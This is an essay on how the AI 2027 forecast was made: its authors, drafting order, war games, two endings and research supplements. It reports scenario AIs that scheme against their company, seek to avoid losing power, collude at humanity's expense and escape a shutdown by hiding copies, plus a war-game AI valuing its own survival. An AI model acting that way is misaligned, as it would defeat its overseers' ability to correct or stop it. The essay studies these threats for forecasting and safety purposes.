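# How the AI 2027 scenario was researched and written

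## What AI 2027 is and where it came from

*AI 2027* is a forecast of how superhuman artificial intelligence might arrive, written as a dated story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it on 3 April 2025. The story opens in mid-2025, moves mostly month by month through 2027, and splits in October of that year into two endings that run to about 2030. A team of five worked on it for more than half a year, with help from the blogger Scott Alexander. They played war games (in which people act as governments, companies and AIs and decide what each would do next), wrote research papers to support the numbers, and collected comments from more than a hundred outside readers. Nearly everything outsiders know about that work comes from the team's launch posts and interviews, which give some conflicting counts and dates.

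*AI 2027* was published as a website. The story is interspersed with boxes of technical explanation that open on a click, and a panel of numbers beside the text changes as the reader scrolls. The AI Futures Project advertised the panel in its launch post, *Our first project*. The PDF edition replaces it with a small chart in the margin at the start of each chapter. The panel gave readers specific figures to dispute. In the comments on the copy of *AI 2027* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, a programmer doubted that the AIs of the day could do professional work, though the panel put them at the bottom of the professional range by mid-2025. One of the authors replied that he was inclined to agree. Five research supplements, published alongside the story, cover timelines, takeoff, computing power, the goals AIs might acquire, and security.

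### The plot

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real one leads. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI help. China's leadership responds by pooling its researchers and chips under a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the safety team has inconclusive evidence that it is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's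 memo in October. A committee of company and government officials must then vote on whether to keep racing or slow down, with DeepCent two months behind. In the "race" ending they keep racing, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense, and in 2030 the AI they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, shuts the model down and builds more transparent successors, and humans stay in charge.

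The authors wrote on the site that they would not recommend either ending as a roadmap, though they prefer the vote to slow down. They have since written more scenarios. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, sets out what the team thinks should happen instead.

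### What kind of forecast it is

AI 2027 is a dated AI scenario, which is a scenario forecast about AI that moves through named months or years. A scenario forecast is a story of the future with dates, written as a best guess at what will happen and not mainly to entertain or argue. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, made this distinction in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun for jasmi.news. He said most fiction sets out to amuse people or prove a point, which makes it dangerous to learn from.

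Forecasters more often estimate the probability that a single event will happen by a certain date. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he regards stories as a complement to that practice. Telling the whole story can expose a plot hole that is easy to miss in an abstract phrase such as "fast takeoff", or show that each step of a strange-sounding possibility makes sense. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Kokotajlo thinks the probability of this exact story coming true is extremely small, and hopes that it will broadly resemble what happens.

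AI 2027 divides its forecast into timelines and takeoff. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates coding and AI far beyond human ability, and the term also refers to the speed of that change. In the story, takeoff begins in March 2027 with the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the best AI company's engineers faster and more cheaply. In the race ending, takeoff lasts nine months, until December 2027, when an AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

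The year in the title has caused confusion, because a forecast can have two different "central" dates. The median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely date. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

| Year | Chance it happens in that year | Chance it has happened by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
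| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| After 2030 | 35%, thinly spread over many years | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has a higher probability. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent. Someone with this forecast can call 2027 the most likely year and also put the odds at better than two to one that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

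The team's real forecasts leaned the same way. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway stage at which AIs improve AI) had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they worked. They left the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s; Eli Lifland's, for the superhuman coder, was 2030. Alexander advised readers to think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. This is consistent with calling 2027 the most likely year. In the table, 2027 is the mode, yet an arrival that year is earlier than 72 per cent of the possibilities.

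A member of the team explained the long tail in the LessWrong comments on *AI 2027*. He expected growth in computing power and progress in algorithms to slow in about 2029, when investment and the supply of human researchers could no longer keep up the pace. If the milestone has not come by then, it may take much longer.

The authors called the story's pace of takeoff through 2027 roughly their median guess on the site, and thought that progress up to five times slower or faster was plausible. The story therefore combines a starting date near the mode with a speed near the median. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later.

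### The workshop and the 2021 post

The project grew out of an exercise that Kokotajlo ran with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to spend a day or two online writing plausible future histories, or "vignettes". Participants would criticise the implausible parts of one another's vignettes, then revise their own and repeat the process. The writing did not need literary merit, and people could take part only as critics. *AI Vignettes Project* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes the same cycle of comments on realism and revision, which was to continue until the objections subsided. AI Impacts hoped to learn whether abstract views about AI, especially extinction stories and safety proposals, could be turned into plausible, concrete accounts.

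The workshop was scheduled for 25 and 26 June 2021, though Kokotajlo's memory of the date is shaky. He first told Sun that it took place in 2019, when he had just left graduate school for a job at AI Impacts, and that his well-known blog post came two years later. He then corrected himself, saying the post must have started at the workshop. His *Vignettes workshop* notice, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 June 2021, gives the June dates and names a different employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was paying for the work. A smaller trial day had taken place some months before. AI Impacts counted two small workshops in all by October 2021, so a forgotten one in 2019 is unlikely.

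He does remember clearly that people understood the task in two ways. Some, including Kokotajlo, started in the present and wrote down events with dates. Many others wrote fiction about a day in a character's life. His example was a woman in 2035 chatting with her AI husband. AI 2027 grew out of the first approach.

His own contribution grew into *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which he posted on 6 August. He wrote the first half at the workshop and the second, harder half afterwards. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and so on. He argued that most authors know how their story ends and arrange events to get there, whereas in reality events unfold from past to future. He also wanted an alternative to purely abstract debates, and he quoted a fellow researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who had asked for someone to describe the world in each year before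 an intelligence explosion.

By his account, the work was uncomfortable. He had to invent a great deal, kept asking himself what would really happen, and in many places left in implausible developments because he could think of nothing better and needed to move on. This is a weakness of writing forwards, because even the guesses the author trusts least become the basis for the next year's. But the method also raised questions he would not otherwise have asked. Once he had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, he had to decide how the chatbots would answer questions about their feelings. He supposed that companies would train them to give a bland official answer, which users would find boring.

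Kokotajlo later guessed that the post took him two months at half-time, or about one person-month. That estimate is generous, since only six weeks passed between the workshop and publication. He said AI 2027 took five people working full-time for more than half a year, which is at least thirty times as much labour.

### The missing sequel

The 2021 post, *What 2026 looks like*, stops at 2026, though Kokotajlo promised to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He and Alexander have given different reasons why he didn't. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it was because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post and limited what he could speculate about in public. In a review he added to the post after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo recalled an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AIs take over. He had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about,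 wanted to publish the rest first, and never finished the draft. When he introduced *AI 2027* on the forums in April 2025, he said simply that he had "chickened out".

The timing favours Kokotajlo's version for 2021, since the story stopped a year before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI's restrictions help explain the silence that followed, but he told jasmi.news that he wrote another scenario at the company, which was never published. He said it taught him that once one firm pulls ahead, the firms a few months behind have an interest in raising the alarm about safety and demanding regulation. The same thing happens in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's American competitors call for immediate regulation in July 2027, too late to slow OpenBrain down.

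The review also shows how much of the sequel's plot already existed. Kokotajlo's median in 2021 was around 2029, and he had imagined takeover in 2027. He wanted this on record because he suspected that readers who expected decades of calm had agreed with the published part without noticing where it led.

### The team

Kokotajlo had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. He publicly broke with the company in mid-2024, and the New York Times covered the split. He founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his 2021 post, which many readers thought had held up unusually well.

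For the first couple of months he worked with Lifland alone. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting programme run by RAND, the American policy research institute, and specialises in predicting AI capabilities. Thomas Larsen, who joined next, had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. He focused on the goals and actions of AI agents. Romeo Dean, who was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard, covered the production and use of AI chips. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits these four with the content of the story and both endings.

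Jonas Vollmer joined after Larsen and before Dean. He ran operations and communications, gave feedback throughout, and helped with the war games and the website. He had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, which employed Kokotajlo at the time of the vignettes workshop. He also helps to manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that invested early in the AI company Anthropic. Alexander cited that investment as evidence of practical forecasting skill, though a sceptic could as easily see it as a financial interest in the industry.

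Alexander volunteered part-time to rewrite the text and help with publicity, and he takes no credit for the forecast. He says he joined in October 2024, while Kokotajlo remembers him arriving "towards the end". Both may be right if he joined in October but did most of his rewriting after the December draft.

The group was strong in forecasting and AI. None of the published biographies mentions work on China, though much of the plot depends on decisions in Beijing. For politics, the team relied on Larsen's experience in Washington and on asking people there, including think-tank staff and congressional aides. Kokotajlo told Sun that nobody knew the answers, so the team used its best guess.

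## Drafting in time order, with war games at the hard points

The team wrote AI 2027 in the order in which its events happen, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 post. They finished one scenario, scrapped it and started again. When the story reached 2027, where extending trends no longer helped much, they paused to play war games before writing more. Most of the dates come from two interviews. Kokotajlo spoke to jasmi.news within months of publication, and Lifland spoke on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, released more than a year after the scenario.

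### The chronology

| Date | Step | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Lifland writes a first draft, with some help from Kokotajlo | Lifland, on AXRP |
| Around mid-2024 | Larsen joins | Lifland, on AXRP |
| Between early and autumn 2024 | The team finishes the practice scenario and scraps most of it | No stated date; inferred from the drafts before and after it |
| October 2024 | Alexander joins | Alexander, on his blog |
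| Autumn to December 2024 | The team writes the draft that becomes the published text | Kokotajlo, to jasmi.news |
| End of December 2024 | More than 100 people comment on that draft | Kokotajlo, to jasmi.news |
| January to March 2025 | The team revises and builds the website while Alexander rewrites | Kokotajlo, to jasmi.news |
| 3 April 2025 | Publication | AI Futures Project |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's accounts differ most on how the work began. Lifland says he wrote the first draft more than a year before publication, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit", and that Larsen arrived about six months later. Kokotajlo remembers working alone with Lifland for "a couple months" before Larsen came. He also says they first wrote the draft that became AI 2027 in December 2024, after working towards it for a couple of months.

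The December date is consistent with Lifland's account, because Lifland is dating the earliest version of the project and Kokotajlo is dating the text that survived. On another occasion, Kokotajlo also said the project started in early 2024. This still doesn't explain the difference between "a couple months" and six months. Kokotajlo left OpenAI only in the spring of 2024, so he may be counting from when he could work on the scenario full-time.

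Kokotajlo and Lifland also count the workers differently. Kokotajlo estimated that five people worked full-time for more than half a year. Lifland told AXRP that only he, Kokotajlo and Larsen were full-time, that Dean worked part-time for most of the project, and that Alexander spent much less time on it than anyone else. The totals are still close. Kokotajlo's estimate comes to more than 30 person-months, while six months of work by Lifland followed by nine months by three people comes to 33, not counting Dean, Vollmer or Alexander.

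Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland dated the practice scenario, the authors' name for their first full scenario. It may be Lifland's first draft or something that grew out of it. Kokotajlo says they basically scrapped the practice scenario, while Lifland says many features of his first draft lasted to the end, though much else changed.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that, as he recalls, SB 1047 passes in an earlier draft. The California bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Legislators introduced it in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so a draft that forecast its passage must have been written between those dates. The published story has no meaningful regulation of AI, which Kokotajlo described as "reading the tea leaves" on the trends.

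The presidential election of November 2024 posed a similar problem. While writing the first draft, the team realised they would have to predict the winner, but they left the question alone once they noticed that the vote would be over by the time they published. They could not do the same with the 2028 election, which the sitting vice-president wins in the story. Kokotajlo said readers shouldn't read much into that result, since he wasn't confident that Vance would even run.

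The team made a small error about SB 1047 in what should have been the easiest part of the story to predict. They began with the end of 2024, which was only a few months away when they were writing. The published story opens in mid-2025, so it can include little of what they wrote about those first months, and readers never got to check those predictions.

### Writing forwards, then starting again

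On the scenario's front page, AI Futures Project said it wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until it reached an ending. "We then scrapped this and did it again." In the PDF edition, the group said it started over "many times", rather than once, until it had a finished scenario that it found plausible. Kokotajlo spoke of a single practice scenario, which fits the front page better. "Many times" may include partial rewrites as well.

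When the team threw away a finished draft and started again, they had a chance to fix guesses they didn't believe, which Kokotajlo had lacked in 2021. A writer who already knows the ending can see which early events matter. For example, the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 keeps DeepCent close enough in October to make the committee's vote a hard one. On a second pass, the writer knows that the vote depends on the theft and can ask whether the theft is likely enough to justify that.

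Rewriting can bring back a problem that Kokotajlo wanted to avoid by writing forwards. He argued that authors who know their ending bend events towards it, and on a second pass they already know one possible ending. AI Futures Project wrote that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending when they wrote the race branch, but outsiders can't check what they intended. The authors also relied on their own sense of what was plausible to decide when to stop.

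Drafts written this way are hard to change late. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the computing power figures after the story was written without changing much else. But moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. This is partly why the story stayed in 2027 after the forecast had moved.

AI Futures Project called the forecast for 2025 and 2026 substantially more grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI in the story speeds up its own development, so the trends are no longer straight. The decisions of a few people in Washington, Beijing and OpenBrain also start to matter more than any trend. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that at this point the team would pause, run a batch of war games, and use them for ideas about how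 to continue.

### How the games work

The team's exercise is a matrix game, a free-form war game with no fixed list of moves. AI Futures Project described the rules on its website before the scenario came out. A player states what their character does and what effect it has. This happens unless somebody objects, in which case the players step out of character for a short discussion and the facilitators make a ruling.

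Suppose the player running China announces a blockade of Taiwan and claims that no more chips will reach America. The player running the United States answers that chips are light enough to fly out. They argue for a few minutes, a facilitator rules that a third of the chips get through, and the game goes on. All the knowledge in a game like this comes from the people at the table, who are supposed to work out what would really happen next.

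A game takes four hours and works with 8 to 14 players, according to AI Futures Project. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. The team chose this moment because it was the last one they felt anything close to confident about. They thought that governments were unlikely to intervene in a big way before then, and that no company was likely to have good enough security to keep China out. After that point, they expected governments to consider extreme moves. An earlier version of the game began at the start of 2027 with a weaker AI, which AI Futures Project called a "weak autonomous remote worker".

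Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session he played in after AI 2027 was published. AI Futures Project lists him among the people who had reviewed the text. A dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One played the American president, another played his chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, so a four-hour game has room for at most eight rounds and perhaps two years of events. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his AI's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

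The games end in very different ways. Somebody develops superintelligence in most of them, and AI Futures Project reported that there are always cyberattacks. Sometimes governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI does what people intended in some games but not in others. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

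### The lie detectors

Kokotajlo's favourite example of something he learned from the games is the lie detector. In one game, players proposed using their very powerful AIs to design a polygraph that could really tell whether a person was lying. The team had not thought of this. They decided it was probably possible, since the AIs in the game were somewhat better than human researchers and thought fifty times as fast.

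He told jasmi.news that the invention then made possible a treaty that had looked impossible. The American and Chinese presidents were negotiating it, and advisers on each side were asking how they could know that the other would keep to it. With the detector, each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of their people were violating the treaty, trying to, or thinking about it. A government could cheat only if its own chain of command didn't know, which made cheating much harder.

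The American president also used the detector at home to test people's loyalty. Many turned out to have been pretending to be loyal, which led to a crisis with a coup and a counter-coup.

Very little of this is in AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, AI Futures Project lists AI-powered lie detection as the last of four ways to verify a treaty between the United States and China, after spying, switching off chips and building monitoring devices into them. It adds that politicians would resist lie detection because it would harm their ability to lie, and that earlier lie detectors were useless. The two countries agree on nothing that month, and the deal they make in July 2028 relies on new chips that will run only an AI built to enforce the treaty. Nobody tests the cabinet's loyalty, and there is no coup in America, though a long explanatory box discusses how one might happen. Lie detectors play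 no part in the bloodless coup in China in 2030, which the AIs on both sides have planned for years.

This fits what Kokotajlo says about the games in general. The team considered turning the events of one game into the scenario, but instead wrote the story from scratch with the games as inspiration. The example also shows how hard that inspiration is to trace, since without Kokotajlo's interview readers could not have guessed that one paragraph in a box about treaties was once the centre of a game.

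### How many games there were

AI Futures Project has given three totals for its tabletop exercises. On the front page, it wrote that about 25 had informed the scenario. On the About page, it cited "more than a dozen" games with "hundreds of different people" and, further down, said it had run the exercise over 30 times.

The number of players gives a rough check on the number of games. Before publication, AI Futures Project reported more than 100 players. At 8 to 14 a game, 100 people fill between 8 and 13 games if nobody plays twice. So "more than a dozen" may date from that time and never have been updated. "Hundreds of different people" means at least 200, which would take 15 games if every game were full and nobody played twice, and more in practice. That fits a total near 25. The figure of over 30 could include games that the team ran for other groups, or games played after the text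 was finished. This is guesswork because none of the three statements is dated.

### What a war game can show

Even 30 games is a small sample for estimating probabilities. An outcome with a 3 per cent chance per game has a 47 per cent chance (0.97 to the 25th power) of not occurring in any of 25 games. This calculation also wrongly treats each game as an independent draw from the real future. The same team designed the games, started them from the same position and ruled on disputes, often for players who already knew the team's views.

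Much of what happens in AI 2027 is a premise of the war games. Every game starts after China has stolen the model, so the games can't show whether the theft would succeed. In Adler's session, AI improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027 whatever the players did to each other. He also pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The games can test how people might react to a fast takeoff, but not whether takeoff would be fast or what a superhuman AI would do.

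Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from a comparable exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which players act as states and AI developers racing towards powerful AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form game and gained stricter rules the following year. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over about four years and found that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between firms and countries that had strong reasons to compete. The AI 2027 team had the same difficulty when they tried to write a good ending.

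Agreement between two separately designed games is stronger evidence than a pattern in one, but it is weaker than it looks, because both games cast the players as racers from the start and the people drawing the lessons had run the sessions. No real race to superintelligence has finished, so the games can't be checked against one. The change in rules also involves a trade-off. Strict rules make games easier to compare, which helps anyone looking for patterns across 43 of them, while loose rules allow ideas the designers never thought of, such as the lie detector, but rely more on the facilitators' judgement.

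One more game shows how much a result can depend on that judgement. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington based on AI 2027. When the AI openly went rogue, the players responded very firmly, shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players discussed the ending, largely agreed that the AI would find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, and concluded that they had lost. The author worried afterwards that a single rogue superintelligence might be enough to destroy humanity, and that by unplugging everything the players had also removed the AIs that might have fought it.

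In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, shutting down Agent-4 works. In the Washington war game, a shutdown failed from a similar start. The difference depends on whether a copy gets out in time, and in the game the people in the room decided the final outcome by shared opinion. They may be right, but the game adds no evidence beyond what they already believed, although losing to a rogue AI for four hours probably made the belief more vivid. The participants' average rating of more than 8 out of 10 isn't evidence for it either, because it measures how useful they found the exercise.

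So the games are useful for finding possibilities but poor for judging how likely those possibilities are. The team mostly used them for the first purpose, taking ideas from the games and relying on their own judgement for the rest.

### Choosing what happens

Writing forwards leaves open how to choose each event. The obvious rule is to pick the likeliest outcome every time, and Lifland explained to AXRP why this goes wrong. Say that each month there is a 3 per cent chance of something drastic. An author who always picks the likeliest outcome will write that nothing drastic happens, month after month, because each time that is 97 per cent likely. Over 24 months, however, the chance of at least one drastic event is

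1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 0.52

or about 52 per cent. The uneventful story remains the likeliest single story, at 48 per cent. A story with one drastic event in, say, the ninth month and none in any other has a probability of only 0.03 × 0.97^23, or 1.5 per cent. But there are a great many eventful stories, and together they are slightly more likely than the quiet one.

The problem gets worse with more kinds of event. A war, an assassination, a market crash and a catastrophic accident could each have a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. With ten such independent risks, the chance of two years without any of them is 0.97^240, or about 0.07 per cent. An author who picks the most likely outcome each time would still write a story in which none of them happens.

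One solution is for the author to pick drastic events at random, giving each kind a 3 per cent chance of occurring each month. A two-year story would then contain an average of 0.72 drastic events of each kind. It would be about as eventful as the author expects the world to be, though the particular events would be arbitrary.

The team had no precise rule for choosing events. Lifland said that on the big questions, such as timing, whether the AIs are misaligned (have goals their makers did not intend) and how far the government gets involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. On smaller points they filled in details they knew were improbable, while trying not to let the story become too normal. He now thinks they probably should have included more crazy events. But any particular crazy event is very unlikely, so each one gives critics something to attack.

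The games support his suspicion. Some include an invasion of Taiwan and a few end in world war, but neither event happens in either ending of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, China prepares an invasion and considers war, then makes a deal. This is weak evidence because the frequencies in the games mean little, though it does come from the team's own games, run from its own starting point.

The AIs' goals are the clearest case of a detail that is probably wrong because it had to be specific. A player in a war game can roll for the AI's values, as Adler did, and get a different result each time, but the story had to settle on one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, more resources and no risk of being shut down. In the story, training turns these means into things that the AI wants for their own sake. Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence,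 and to avoid losing power. Lifland recalled, without being sure of the figure, that the authors gave this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

### The two endings

The team finished the race ending first. AI Futures Project wrote that this ending followed what seemed most plausible to them, and that they then went back to the October 2027 vote to write a more hopeful branch from the same premises. For that branch, the team assumed that humans stay in control and asked what would most likely have led there. AI Futures Project wrote in a footnote that this was harder overall, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. The branch took several attempts. The team was also now working towards an ending chosen in advance, which Kokotajlo had objected to in 2021, although they were open about it.

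AI Futures Project may not have followed this order strictly. On an earlier web page, some time after mid-October 2024, it announced that it had written two "scenario endings" continuing from the war game's starting position through 2028 and beyond. It called them a very tentative best guess, informed by what tends to happen in the games. If those were early versions of the published endings, both existed in some form before the December draft, and the games influenced them more than they influenced the rest of the story. The team could have drawn on general tendencies across many games without copying any single game.

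AXRP asked Lifland why a forecast needs two endings when its authors think one is more likely. He gave several reasons, though he said he was trying to remember which had mattered most. The team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions separate it from failure. They worried that a single ending would make people think they were more certain of doom than they were. They also hoped to appeal to more kinds of reader, and they found it useful to try writing both endings.

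The team learned most from an ending they failed to write. The slowdown in AI 2027 lasts only a few months, which happens to be long enough to make the AIs safe. The team spent a while trying to write an ending that would still turn out well if a few months weren't enough, but couldn't come up with anything that seemed realistic. A long pause requires the United States and China to hold back at the same time, and the team found it very hard to write a path from the world of October 2027 to one where both governments would do this.

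The ending AI Futures Project published relies on a short pause and a lot of luck. The committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Isolated copies of Agent-4 contradict one another under questioning, which gives researchers enough evidence to shut it down. By January 2028 they have found a training method that gives an AI the right goals. Meanwhile the president has forced OpenBrain's American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. By April OpenBrain has a superintelligence that seems safe, but AIs have written most of the safety tests. Some researchers beg for more time but don't get it.

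Lifland said all the authors would agree that the people in this ending could not have been very confident of success. The authors wrote on the site that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a friendly review from the institute where Larsen used to work, called the race ending the only realistic path and found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. MIRI is among the most pessimistic groups in the field, so its criticism is unsurprising, but the AI 2027 authors conceded much of the point themselves.

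The team explored many other branches but did not publish them. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas early on, wrote his own branch, which the About page links to. The team later used the long pause that they had been unable to make realistic in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after what Rodriguez and Cox call a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the plan's methods as slower research, more openness from the companies, and power spread over more companies and countries. The earlier attempts had failed because the team couldn't believe that governments would probably choose a long pause. *Plan A* is a proposal, so it didn't require that belief.

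## The research supplements and how far they shaped the story

The war games took the pace of AI progress and the theft of the American model as given. The team argued for these and several other premises in five research supplements. For computing power, the team came close to building a model first and then writing a story to illustrate the results, but it did not arrive at the year in the title this way. A reader could easily assume that the models came first throughout, because the team wrote on AI 2027's *Research* page that the story "relies on several key forecasts" and presented the supplements as the research supporting them.

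### What the supplements cover

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much computing power the world would have for AI and who would have it. He measured it in Nvidia H100 chips, and expected the world's stock to grow from the equivalent of 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. In his model, chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories produce 1.65 times as many, so computing power grows roughly 2.25-fold a year. He expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5 to 20 per cent, giving it 40 times as much computing power. OpenBrain has the same share in the slowdown ending until the forced sale. At least one figure in the story is imprecise. AI Futures Project wrote that OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with 10^28 operations, "a thousand times more than GPT-4", but it put GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, which makes the ratio 500.

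Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, asked what an AI like Agent-3 would want after its training. It might adopt the goals in the company's written rules, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might want high scores in training for their own sake, or things that merely went along with high scores, such as knowledge and resources. He also included an "other" category. In the story, Agent-4 wants things that went along with high scores. In support of this outcome, Kokotajlo argued that many different goals would earn high scores in training, and that AI experiments and human evolution both provide some evidence for it. He also raised the objection that the intended goals would earn high scores too, so the AI might just as well learn those. He said the team was extremely uncertain.

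Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, used a five-level scale from RAND to assess how well companies could protect their models. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs with $1,000, and a company at level 5 can stop the strongest states spending up to $1 billion. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, which isn't enough to reliably stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. Getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year even with a top-priority government effort. Dean also drew on anonymous workshop polls, in which security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. This is useful evidence on a question the war games could not test, although the poll asked about 2030 and the theft in the story happens in February 2027.

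In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each stage, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help, then worked out how much AI would speed them up. They put 19 years of human work between an AI that matches the best AI researchers and one that is vastly better. That work takes nine months at 25 times human speed and less than a month at 250 times. They expected the speed to rise along the way, so their projected dates for the two milestones are four months apart. The estimates of human research time are very rough. For the final stage, the median is 95 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 2.4 years to a million years. Lifland told AXRP that the biggest weakness of the method is that it's hard to know how to even ask people about these numbers.

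The last supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic worked on it with the forecasting company FutureSearch. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, a research group that measures what AIs can do.

The dates and effects in this table come mostly from what Kokotajlo and Lifland later remembered.

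| Supplement | Question | Method | Main result | When the team made it | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power will AI companies have? | Project chip efficiency and production, then divide the total among companies | The world's stock grows tenfold by December 2027 | First version in early 2024 | Fed it directly |
| AI goals | What will AIs want after training? | List six hypotheses and argue for and against each | No hypothesis is a clear winner | Early versions came before the team chose the AIs' goals | Fed it directly |
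| Security | Can companies protect their models? | RAND's security levels and workshop polls | China can steal Agent-2 in early 2027 | Alongside the story, no stated date | Mostly checked it, and informed choices about cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | How long from superhuman coder to superintelligence? | Human research time, adjusted for AI speed-up | About one year | Early version for the drafts, final version at the last minute | Fed the choice of milestones, otherwise checked or explained it |
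| Timelines | When will the superhuman coder arrive? | Two simulations, adjusted by judgement | Medians from 2028 to 2033 | Crude version early, published version near the end | Checked it or explained it afterwards |

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two timelines models extends a trend that METR found. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take those people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success.

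Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of H, and today's horizon is h. The number of doublings it takes to get there is

n = log2(H/h)

If every doubling takes the same time d, the wait is n × d. If each doubling takes r times as long as the last, the doublings take d, then dr, then dr², and so on. Together they take

d(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

METR's data gave a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the second figure was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months.

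Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about H. Lifland started from the idea that an AI that fairly consistently does six-month tasks could automate large coding projects. He raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were often new to the code. On problems from METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. His 80 per cent interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. He pointed out that the people METR timed would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might not need a very long horizon to outperform humans at much of the work.

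These are working years of 2,000 hours. Lifland's ten years is therefore 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times a quarter of an hour, and log2(80,000) is about 16.3. Jurkovic's month and a half is 240 hours, which takes 9.9 doublings. With their other central values, the formulas give these waits from March 2025:

| Growth of the time horizon | Lifland's odds | Lifland's wait | Jurkovic's odds | Jurkovic's wait |
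|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time (r = 0.9) | 45% | 37 months | 40% | 29 months |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45% | 73 months | 50% | 45 months |
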